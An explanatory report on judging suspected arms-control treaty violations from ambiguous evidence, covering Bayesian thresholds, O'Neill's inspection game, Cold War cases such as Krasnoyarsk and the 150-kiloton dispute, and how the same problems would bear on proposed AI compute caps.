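# Judging suspected treaty violations from ambiguous evidence: how worst-case reading leads to false accusations, from Iraq to AI compute caps

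## What a false accusation is and who makes the judgement

States that sign an arms control treaty have to judge from all available evidence whether their partners are keeping it, which specialists call compliance assessment. The evidence usually fits both guilt and innocence. In the 1980s the United States government charged that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the treaty limit on the explosive power of underground nuclear tests. Joint measurements that the two countries later made at their test sites resolved the charge in the Soviet Union's favor. The same problem would arise under an agreement to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers have proposed but no states have signed.

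### Four outcomes

A state either cheats or complies, and its treaty partner either charges it with a violation or does not.

| | The partner makes the charge | The partner makes no charge |
|---|---|---|
| **The state is cheating** | Correct charge | Miss |
| **The state is complying** | False accusation | Correct silence |

A false accusation is a charge of violation against a state that was complying on the point charged. A charge that a state broke a clause it kept is false even if the state broke another clause of the same treaty. A miss is a real violation that nobody charges. A false alarm is a warning, by a machine or a person, of something that is not happening. A radar operator who reports missiles that do not exist has raised a false alarm, which leads to a false accusation only if a government relies on it to charge another state.

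The table sorts charges by whether they are true, not by how careful the accuser was. A government can weigh its evidence well and still make a false accusation, or guess and be right. It chooses a column without knowing which row it is in, and it may never find out unless inspectors get in or archives open.

Judging a suspected violation is difficult when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it could turn up whether or not the other side was cheating. Worst-case reading assumes the most dangerous explanation is true. A government that reads evidence this way will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent states. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft complained of Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites, and who presented worst-case analysis as proven fact. Writing in the mid-2000s, after a career in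 arms control at the US State Department, he thought governments had since made the opposite mistake and become reluctant to face inconvenient violations.

### Three judgements inside one charge

A charge of violation contains judgements about what somebody saw, what it means, and whether it breaks the rule. In public debate, people tend to treat these three judgements as one.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions but has not entered into force, a minister who announced a violation could be making a false accusation even if analysts were right about what a state was doing and why. Suppose a satellite photographs new drilling and cables at an old test site. The photograph may be enough to establish that the drilling is there, but not that it is preparation for a nuclear test, since the same work might serve maintenance or an experiment that stops short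 of a nuclear explosion. Even if the crew is preparing a test, the treaty does not forbid preparation. Ifft explains that the negotiators discussed this explicitly and banned only the explosion. Clear signs of preparation do not even entitle another party to ask for an on-site inspection. The American view was that a state might prepare in order to cheat, but might equally want to be ready to withdraw from the treaty and then test lawfully.

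Loose vocabulary makes it easier for listeners to mistake a statement about what a country could do for a finding about what it has done. Ifft singles out the word "capability". Saying that a country has the capability to make biological weapons sounds dire, but it is true of any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry. He cites American remarks about Cuba as an example.

Intentions are even harder to judge. Iran was the obvious example when Ifft wrote. Even if all governments had agreed on every fact about its nuclear programme, they would still have had to decide what Iran meant to do with it.

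### Unclear facts and unclear rules

Sometimes the facts are in doubt. A seismic station records a tremor in a region that has both earthquakes and a test site, and nobody can yet tell whether it was an earthquake or a test. More or better data can in principle resolve this kind of doubt.

Better sensors cannot resolve doubt about what a treaty's wording means. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Allan Krass's book *Verification: how much is enough?* (1985), describes a case from SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, known as telemetry, back to its makers, and the other side picks up the signals with its own antennas. An understanding attached to the treaty allowed each party to encrypt its telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with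 the provisions of the Treaty". The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt its telemetry in the mid-1970s, and in January 1984 President Reagan included the practice in a list of alleged Soviet violations that he sent to Congress.

SALT II's clause on encryption gave no usable measure of when encrypting telemetry impeded verification. The same telemetry revealed a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can deliver, which the treaty limited, and helped to estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not regulate. A party could therefore encrypt and claim that it was hiding only what the other side had no right to know. Much American monitoring also relied on ground stations in third countries, which the Soviet Union had never accepted as legitimate. The United States never ratified SALT II, so the clause had no force in international law.

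Negotiators sometimes leave such gaps knowingly. Five American–Soviet agreements of the 1970s rely on "national technical means" of verification, meaning each state's own satellites, antennas and other sensors. None of the five defines the phrase, although SALT II defines much less important terms in detail. According to *Technology and politics*, the United States did not want to discuss its more sensitive systems and feared that an incomplete list would leave any omitted system unprotected. American negotiators supposed that Moscow did not want to recognise American listening posts in third countries. The vagueness spared both sides long negotiations and left room for new technology, but it also allowed each to accuse the other in good faith.

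A government can also apply worst-case reading to the treaty's text by treating the strictest interpretation of a clause as the only one. It can then get every fact right and still accuse a state that has not violated the treaty. Where the parties never agreed on what a clause means, the table of four outcomes cannot be applied, because "complying" has no fixed meaning until they do.

### Who judges, and what each may decide

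Arms control practitioners distinguish between monitoring and verification, which are done by different people. Monitoring is gathering data, and verification is judging, at the political level, whether a party is keeping its obligation.

**Collectors** run the satellites, the seismic stations and the antennas. They decide where to look and report what they recorded.

**Analysts**, most of them in intelligence services, judge what the records probably mean and how confident anyone should be in that judgement. They may advise that a violation is likely, but they have no authority to accuse another state.

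**Political leaders** have the authority to declare a violation. In the United States, the State Department sends Congress a yearly compliance report, in classified and unclassified versions, in which it sometimes charges a country outright with a "violation". Leaders also judge how serious a violation is. A missed deadline or an incorrect figure in a declaration breaks a treaty, but is less serious than a breach that shifts a military balance. The law of treaties reserves the term "material breach" for repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Ifft recalls that Cold War governments sometimes felt forced to give a judgement before anyone had gathered and analysed all the data, because accusations caused an uproar in the media.

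**International inspectorates** have narrower powers than their public standing might suggest. Under the bilateral treaties that Ifft describes, an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This restriction makes inspections less confrontational. It also exists because a compliance judgement may need information from all sources, and a team sees only one place at a time. Under the large multilateral treaties, a body of member states makes the collective judgement. One example is the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Such bodies usually speak of "noncompliance" and may refer a case to the United Nations. The IAEA board referred North Korea in 2003, and the UN had taken no action by the time Ifft wrote. Only the Security Council can make decisions that bind states.

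Those who hold the evidence are seldom neutral. National intelligence services withhold material from international bodies for fear of exposing how they obtained it, and small states often have little evidence of their own. Ifft asks how Bolivia is supposed to reach an informed view on technical activities in Iran. He proposes that national services point inspectors towards suspicious sites without revealing the source of the tip, though he concedes that an unexplained tip carries less weight. An inspectorate may know enough to find a state in noncompliance, but it should be careful about certifying compliance, because it may not have seen everything. It can still report that it found no evidence for a particular allegation, and governments that want a guilty verdict have to accept that answer too.

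### Chips, training and compute caps

The AI system behind a chatbot is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the system's output, and each round takes a vast amount of simple arithmetic. Most of that arithmetic can be done at the same time, so developers use specialised chips, many made by the American company Nvidia, that perform thousands of calculations at once. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

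Suppose a training run takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A single chip would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand chips would need 5 million seconds, about 58 days, if the work divided perfectly between them. In practice the chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers tend to put them close together and join them with fast links.

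A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute that a state or company may use to train an AI system, or may gather in one place. It is hard to police because the chips have other uses. Finished AI systems run on the same kind of chips that trained them, scientists use such chips for simulations, and developers would need them to train smaller systems that the cap allowed. A hall of twenty thousand chips is therefore almost inherently ambiguous evidence, much as telemetry was.

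Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it began to cheat, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. On the figures above, a state that lawfully owned 20,000 chips for serving customers and switched them all to a forbidden run would finish in about 58 days. With 100,000 chips, it would need less than 12 days. A larger lawful stock leaves the state's partners less time to notice a possible violation and ask about it, which makes it more tempting to assume the worst at the first sign.

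The drafters of a compute cap would face the same choice as the test-ban negotiators. If the agreement limited only the size of a training run, moving chips into one hall would be legal preparation, but if it limited the number of chips in one place, the same move could be a violation.

### Where matters stand between the United States and China

As of early December 2026, no international agreement caps compute. The limits on China's access to advanced chips are American export rules. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. In November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. A company that evades these rules breaks American law, but China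 has no compute treaty to violate.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in the United States in September, as part of their existing trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

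In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and open a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

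Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the meeting contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is looser wording. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. If one government accused the other of breaking the understanding, they would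 first have to settle what the two presidents had agreed.

China and the United States set 27 November for the second round of their AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue to open") on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Neither side has announced a limit on compute as a subject for discussion, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI.

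## Weighing a miss against a false accusation

A government deciding whether to accuse a treaty partner of cheating needs to estimate the probability that the partner has cheated, given everything it knows, and the threshold above which accusing is better than staying silent. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991), a working paper from York University in Canada, explains how to find both the probability and the threshold, and why both depend on what the partner expects the government to do.

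### From evidence to a probability

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a treaty partner is making forbidden missiles at a factory that is allowed to make space rockets. This is its prior probability. A satellite then photographs covered railway wagons leaving the factory at night. Analysts judge that there would be a 60% chance of seeing such wagons if the factory were making missiles and a 10% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6.

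Now imagine 100 factories in this position. Ten make missiles, and six of those send out wagons at night. Ninety comply, and nine of those send out wagons too. Fifteen factories show the sign and six of them are guilty, so the probability of a violation is 6/15, or 40%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

*p* = *qg* / (*qg* + (1 − *q*)*i*)

Here *q* is the prior probability of guilt, *g* the probability of seeing the evidence if the partner is guilty, and *i* the probability of seeing it if the partner is innocent. The arithmetic is quicker with odds. If *g*/*i* is 6, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9.

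The partner is still more likely innocent than guilty, although the evidence is six times more likely if it is guilty. An analyst who had started at 50% would now be at 86%, and one who had started at 1% would be at about 6%. All three reason correctly from the same photographs. O'Neill stresses that a prior isn't necessarily prejudice, since it may rest on long experience of the other government's aims.

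Analysts can also go wrong by calculating only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Some of the statistical studies O'Neill surveyed calculated only the probability of the evidence if the other side had complied, and inferred a violation when that probability was low. A test of whether a Soviet explosion exceeded the treaty limit of 150 kilotons could work this way. The inference fails if the evidence would be just as improbable after a violation.

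### From a probability to a charge

The threshold depends on what the four outcomes in the table of the previous section are worth to the government. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, which is how much worse it is to leave a cheat uncharged than to charge it. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation, which is how much worse it is to charge an innocent partner than to leave it alone. A charge then gains *M* with probability *p* and loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth making when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

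accuse when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold for making a charge is a 1/5, or 20%, probability of guilt. Out of five cases at exactly 20%, on average one partner is guilty and four are innocent. Charging all five avoids one miss but makes four false accusations, which together are as bad as the miss. The night wagons, at 40%, would justify a charge. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the government should keep investigating without making a charge.

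Estimating the harm each error would do is much harder than doing the division. *The politics of verification*, another chapter of Krass's 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a proposal to end production of nuclear explosives. It would have counted monitoring as adequate if it could reliably catch secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. One per cent a year seems militarily trivial, but it was enough for at least 1,000 warheads. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, remarked that a president who called that adequate would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*. A miss that seems minor to a general can therefore do a politician serious harm.

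### Why a detection rate is not enough

A verification system that accuses the partner whatever the evidence will catch every cheat. Judging a system therefore requires knowing both the share of cheats and the share of innocent partners that it leads the government to accuse. O'Neill calls these the hit probability and the false alarm probability. His "false alarm" is what this report calls a false accusation.

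A government that demands less evidence charges more cheats and more innocents. Plotting the share of cheats charged against the share of innocents charged, for every possible evidence threshold, gives what O'Neill calls the identification curve and engineers call the receiver operating characteristic.

Suppose a system gives only two readings, "guilty" and "innocent", and reads "guilty" for 76% of cheats and 10% of compliant partners. Each policy for making accusations can be plotted as a point showing the share of compliant partners accused, then the share of cheats accused. Never accusing gives (0%, 0%), accusing on every "guilty" reading gives (10%, 76%), accusing on a random half of those readings gives (5%, 38%), and always accusing gives (100%, 100%). The curve consists of two straight lines joining these points. The slope of each line is a likelihood ratio, 7.6 for a "guilty" reading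 and 0.27 for an "innocent" one. A worthless system would produce the diagonal, where cheats and compliant partners are equally likely to be accused. One system is better than another if its curve lies above and to the left.

The prior probability of a violation and the harm from each kind of error determine only where on the curve a government should operate. It should accuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − *q*)/*q* × *F*/*M*, where *q* is the prior, *F* is the harm from a false accusation and *M* is the harm from a miss. With a prior of 10%, *F* = 1 and *M* = 4, the threshold is 2.25, so this government would accuse on a "guilty" reading alone.

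American officials of the SALT II period described their monitoring with one number. O'Neill cites Defense Secretary Brown's 1979 explanation to the Senate that "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation, "low" meant 10% to 50%, and "very low" meant less than 10%. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) used similar labels. It rated most of the treaty's limits on weapon numbers "high" or "high-moderate", and a few provisions "low". A footnote explained that the labels referred to monitoring uncertainties, expressed as quantities or as probabilities of detection, and not to military significance.

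The public findings do not give the probability that intelligence would indicate a violation that had not occurred. The committee knew that intelligence could err in that direction, since it recalled the "missile gap", an American overestimate of Soviet forces. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the Carter White House nonetheless treated the findings as confirmation that the treaty was "adequately verifiable".

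Identification curves are easiest to draw for earthquakes and underground explosions, because seismologists have records of both. Past testers were not trying to hide, though, so the curve may overstate how well the system would identify a concealed test. For most treaties the evidence includes human judgement, and O'Neill thought it more realistic to use the curves to think clearly than to make real decisions.

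### O'Neill's game

So far we have taken the government's prior as given. But a partner's temptation to cheat depends on how likely it thinks an accusation is, which depends on the government's threshold for making one, which depends on the prior. O'Neill used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, to resolve this circularity.

His game has two players, an Observer and an Inspectee. The Inspectee first learns how much it would gain by cheating without being charged, a value O'Neill calls *A*, and then decides whether to cheat. The Observer sets a threshold, examines the evidence, and accuses or stays silent. Both know how good the verification system is and how much the other values each outcome, except that the Observer knows only how probable each value of *A* is.

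The Observer most wants compliance without an accusation and least wants a miss. The Inspectee most wants to cheat without being accused and least wants to cheat and be accused. O'Neill proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing its own even if it knew the other's. In it, the Inspectee cheats if *A* is above a certain cut-off, and the Observer accuses if the evidence is above a certain strength. The solution also gives the prior probability of cheating.

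In his main example, the Observer gets 1 if the Inspectee complies and is not accused, −1 for a miss, and 0 for any accusation, true or false, because it ends the agreement. Either error therefore leaves the Observer 1 point worse off than the correct decision would, so the threshold for accusing is a 50% chance of cheating. The Inspectee gets 0 for complying, accused or not, and −1 for cheating and being accused. *A* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

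O'Neill compared two verification systems, each with a single indicator. The first five rows below are his results, and the last three follow from his equilibrium strategies, for 1,000 plays of the game.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" if the Inspectee cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Probability that the Inspectee cheats | 53% | 12% |
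| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |
| Misses | 364 | 62 |
| False accusations | 103 | 55 |
| Correct charges | 170 | 55 |

With the improved indicator, the Observer accuses on 62% of "guilty" readings and never on an "innocent" one. With the original, it accuses on every "guilty" reading and on 2.6% of "innocent" ones, because the indicator is so weak that accusing less often would not deter much cheating.

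### Why the better system leaves more doubt

A "guilty" reading from the improved indicator is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the Inspectee knows about the improvement and cheats far less, so the Observer starts from a 12% probability of cheating, and a "guilty" reading raises it only to 50%. If the Inspectee had kept cheating 53% of the time, the same reading would have made the Observer 90% sure. A sensible government would ask whether its partner would dare to cheat under such a system, and would allow that the indicator might be wrong.

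If the Inspectee never cheated, every "guilty" reading would be wrong, so the Observer would stop accusing and the Inspectee would again gain by cheating. Some cheating therefore persists. In equilibrium, the Inspectee cheats 11.6% of the time, the rate at which a "guilty" reading raises the Observer's belief in a violation to exactly its 50% threshold for accusing.

The improved system is still better by O'Neill's definition, because whatever policy the Observer followed before, it can now choose one that charges more cheats and fewer innocents. It also makes fewer errors of both kinds. O'Neill's paper gives the Observer's expected benefit as .727 with the original indicator and .891 with the improved one, but the values he states actually give about 0 and 0.77, which preserves the ranking and widens the gap. The Observer would also get zero by ending the agreement outright, so the original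 system is worth nothing to it in this example.

O'Neill was criticizing the Reagan administration. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, had told the Senate in 1981 that the administration would seek verification provisions that limited "the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". Earlier administrations had asked whether verification would allow a timely response to cheating that mattered militarily. O'Neill thought the older standard was rightly based on consequences, while Rostow's was based on the observing government's state of mind.

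A better system can lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improvement cuts the share of compliant partners who get a "guilty" reading from 20% to 10%, but raises the share of cheats who get one only from 44% to 46%. The Observer becomes more cautious about accusing, and the share of innocents it accuses falls from 24% to 10%. The Inspectee anticipates this and cheats 14.3% of the time, up from 12.5%. O'Neill calls such a system "sluggish" because it suits an Observer that is slow to accuse, and calls the opposite kind "hair-trigger".

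*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018), which concerns deception in general, not arms control, separates the same two properties. It measures a detector's quality by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, and its aggressiveness by its detection rate minus the share of innocents it correctly clears. The quality of O'Neill's sluggish indicator rose from 0.24 to 0.36, while its aggressiveness fell from −0.36 to −0.44. The paper also found points at which a small change in the detector flips the players' behaviour, so a modest technical upgrade may have a large effect.

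### Where worst-case reading enters

Worst-case reading can distort the prior, the likelihood ratio or the estimated harm of missing a violation. The night wagons example, in which a careful government estimates a 40% chance of a violation, shows how much each distortion matters.

If an analyst raises the prior from 10% to 30% on the assumption that such a partner must be up to something, the probability of a violation becomes 72%. In O'Neill's game, a government makes the same mistake of using too high a prior if it upgrades its sensors but keeps assuming the old rate of cheating. It will feel 90% sure of a violation when it should be 50% sure.

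The likelihood ratio grows when analysts neglect innocent explanations. If they put the chance of seeing night wagons at an honest factory at 2% instead of 10%, the ratio rises to 30 and the probability to 77%. If they treat the dangerous explanation as the only one, they are setting that chance at zero, and any evidence will make them certain. Counting one clue twice also inflates the probability. Two independent signs with a ratio of 3 each would raise a 10% prior to 50%, but if both come from the same informant, they may justify only 25%.

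The Senate committee's 1979 advice carried some of this risk. The committee wanted outside experts to imagine ways the Soviet Union might cheat, and analysts to derive "warning signs" from them. That is a good way to work out what cheating would look like, but the committee did not also propose estimating how often a compliant Soviet Union would produce the same signs. It did ask for periodic competing analyses by experts with different views.

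Finally, a government can give more weight to a miss. If it treats a miss as 24 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold for accusing falls to 4%. Even if no wagons appear, the probability of a violation falls only from 10% to 4.7%, so the government accuses its partner whether or not it sees them. The "one percent doctrine" of the George W. Bush years, read as a threshold, would require treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false accusation.

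A bad prior or likelihood ratio is a factual error, but how bad a missed violation would be is a value judgment, and a government may be right to consider it very bad. Such a government should accuse at a lower probability of violation, without raising its estimate of that probability. Raising the estimate too would count the same concern twice.

In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash off southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Sceptics objected that the rough ocean there was an unlikely place for a test. One could reply that a state hiding a test would choose an unlikely place, but O'Neill's model supports the sceptics on this point. When cheating becomes more costly, the Inspectee cheats less and the Observer should demand more evidence.

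### When a low threshold is right

*M* measures the harm a charge would prevent, which may be far less than the harm the violation does. If nobody could reverse a disastrous violation once it came to light, *M* is low because a charge would change little. A low threshold makes most sense when a violation would be grave, an early charge could still stop it, and waiting for better evidence would use up the time left to act. It also makes sense when *F* is small because a mistaken charge would do little damage, as when the partner expects questions and can answer them easily.

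A private question should therefore require less evidence than a public charge. The Senate committee reported that the United States had halted an expansion of Soviet concealment by pressing the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the two countries' confidential forum for compliance questions. O'Neill's Observer can only accuse or say nothing.

A government that accuses at a 20% probability of a violation must also accept that four in five of the charges it makes right at that threshold will be false. False charges can give honest partners less reason to comply. In O'Neill's main example, an innocent Inspectee loses nothing when the Observer accuses it. If it lost half as much as an accused cheat, complying would be less attractive, and the Observer would have to accuse on 64% of "guilty" readings instead of 62% to keep cheating at the same level.

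### What later models confirm and qualify

O'Neill's model is an inspection game, a type of model that dates from the early 1960s, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. With a fixed quota, an inspector who uses an inspection on a doubtful tremor has fewer left to deter a real test. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, catalogue the many later games, some of which grew out of monitoring nuclear material.

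Much of this work agrees with O'Neill about the basic structure. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that inspection games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose partly at random, as O'Neill's Observer does on "guilty" readings. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) supports using two error rates, showing that they are enough to determine the inspector's best test if the players do not care when a violation is discovered.

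The main disagreement is over whether an inspector can commit to a policy in advance. In Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who commits to a randomised schedule induces the other side to behave legally for as long as inspections remain. Commitment would also work in O'Neill's example. If the Observer could commit to accusing on 66% of the improved indicator's "guilty" readings, no Inspectee would gain by cheating, and the Observer's benefit would rise from 0.77 to 0.93. But the Observer would then know that every accusation it made was false. O'Neill rejected such commitments because he saw no political mechanism that would force a government to wreck a treaty by accusing a partner it believed innocent.

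Real inspected parties also seem to cheat less often than those in the games. According to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, the inspected party complies in the vast majority of cases, and both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development, in which a country that secretly pushes ahead gains only if nobody finds out within a certain window. With a window of 12 months, a 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. SIPRI's chapter discussed whether deterrence needs a 90% chance of detection or only about 30%, and with this model's payoffs the lower figure is enough. Yet a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as many findings a month, and in the model countries will accept only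 so much verification before its burden outweighs the benefits of cooperation. As with the 1979 ratings, nobody can judge the system by its 32% chance of detection without also knowing its false-accusation rate.

When several states decide together, their voting rule also sets a threshold. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares voting rules within a coalition by the probabilities of "true" and "false" retaliation. The same reasoning applies to a treaty body that votes on noncompliance. If any one member could trigger a finding, the body would catch more violators than if it required unanimity, but it would also condemn more compliant states.

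### The limits of the model

O'Neill offered his model as a framework for reasoning and warned against using it for numerical predictions. In the model, one side monitors the other, and only the monitored side, the Inspectee, can cheat. The Inspectee must either comply or cheat fully, and cannot reply to an accusation. O'Neill also excluded disputes about what the treaty means, which account for some past accusations. He assumed that every Inspectee would rather cheat undetected than comply. He acknowledged that this describes how rivals see each other, and it may not describe their real interests.

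SIPRI's chapter, published six years before O'Neill's paper, was harsher about the whole approach. It said game theory could give an interesting qualitative picture of some decisions but called it "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the simplifications needed to solve the games. This criticism applies to treating 12% or 50% as an estimate for an actual treaty. The argument for doubting a "guilty" reading from a good system requires only that the partner knows how good the system is and cares about being caught.

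Governments often hide how good their monitoring systems are. If the Inspectee in O'Neill's example did not know about the improved indicator, it would keep cheating 53% of the time, and the Observer could be 90% confident in a "guilty" reading. The evidence would be clearer, but there would be far more violations than if the Inspectee knew. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator on SALT II, suspected that American monitoring was better than the Soviet Union believed, and that Moscow would worry more about cheating if it knew.

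## Checking the record of earlier accusations

An assessor often has to estimate both the prior probability and the likelihood ratio by judgement, and can check that judgement against earlier accusations of the same kind. If an agency has called six tremors "probable tests" and four of them turned out to be earthquakes, its seventh "probable" deserves less confidence than the word implies. The assessor should look up the record before studying the new evidence, which might otherwise bias the choice of cases.

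Charges are of the same kind if they depend on the same sort of question. O'Neill classed six of the twelve violations that the Reagan administration alleged in 1987 as disputes about facts, two as disputes about the meaning of treaty language and two as both. Of the other two, even the administration's critics accepted one, and the other depended on a secret Soviet-American understanding. The table leaves out disputes about wording.

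| Charge | Evidence at the time | Later finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk breaks the ABM Treaty (1984) | Its location and direction | Soviet admission, 1989 | Right |
| A military laboratory caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk (1980) | Reports of deaths near the laboratory | Russian admission, 1992 | Right |
| Soviet nuclear tests exceed 150 kilotons (1984) | Seismic waves | Joint measurements in 1988 correct the estimates | Wrong |
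| Soviet-supplied toxins fall on Laos and Cambodia as "yellow rain" (1981) | Refugees' accounts, toxins in a few samples | The yellow spots are bee droppings | Never substantiated |
| Russia tests a nuclear device in the Arctic (1997) | A tremor, activity at the test site | A small earthquake | Wrong |
| Russia (charged in 2019) and China (charged in 2026) test at very low yields | Little made public | The monitoring network reports no matching explosion | Open |

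### Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. A large radar that gives warning of an attack might also help guide such a defence, so the treaty allowed new warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty permitted anywhere.

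Reagan's January 1984 report to Congress found that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (fact sheet, Reagan Library (1984)). The next report, in February 1985, dropped the words "almost certainly" (Reagan Library). By 1987 the administration said it had "conclusive evidence" that the radar was mainly for detecting missiles, and pointed out that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning screen (Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*). In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

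Under the treaty, the radar's legality depended on its location and the direction it faced, both of which satellites could photograph. Only its purpose was open to argument. The 1987 report also treated the radar as one of several signs that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory, which it never built. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, calls the radar a clear-cut violation that had no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

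In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would suggest a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said the military had caused the outbreak. That year he also renounced the biological weapons programme Russia had inherited (Spring, 1999, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

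### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limit even though neither had ratified the treaty. Because nobody can predict a yield exactly, they agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, explain the procedure. Stations around the world record the first waves to arrive, called P waves. Analysts take the height of the wave, divide it by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm, and correct for distance. Averaged over many stations, this gives the magnitude, *M*. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, *q*, in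 kilotons:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

American analysts had derived the constants *A* and *B* from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara whose yields were known. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore looks larger from a distance than one of equal yield in Nevada. The bias correction is meant to remove this difference.

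The American values of *A* and *B* were classified, but this example assumes a *B* of 0.75. If the true bias is 0.35 of a magnitude unit, an analyst who ignores it will estimate a 150-kiloton explosion at about 440 kilotons, and one who corrects for only 0.20 will estimate it at about 240. American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula overestimated an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska as 300 kilotons.

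Whether the Soviet Union appeared to have cheated depended largely on the choice of correction. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, those who believed in Soviet cheating put the yields of the largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions of 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to 150 kilotons.

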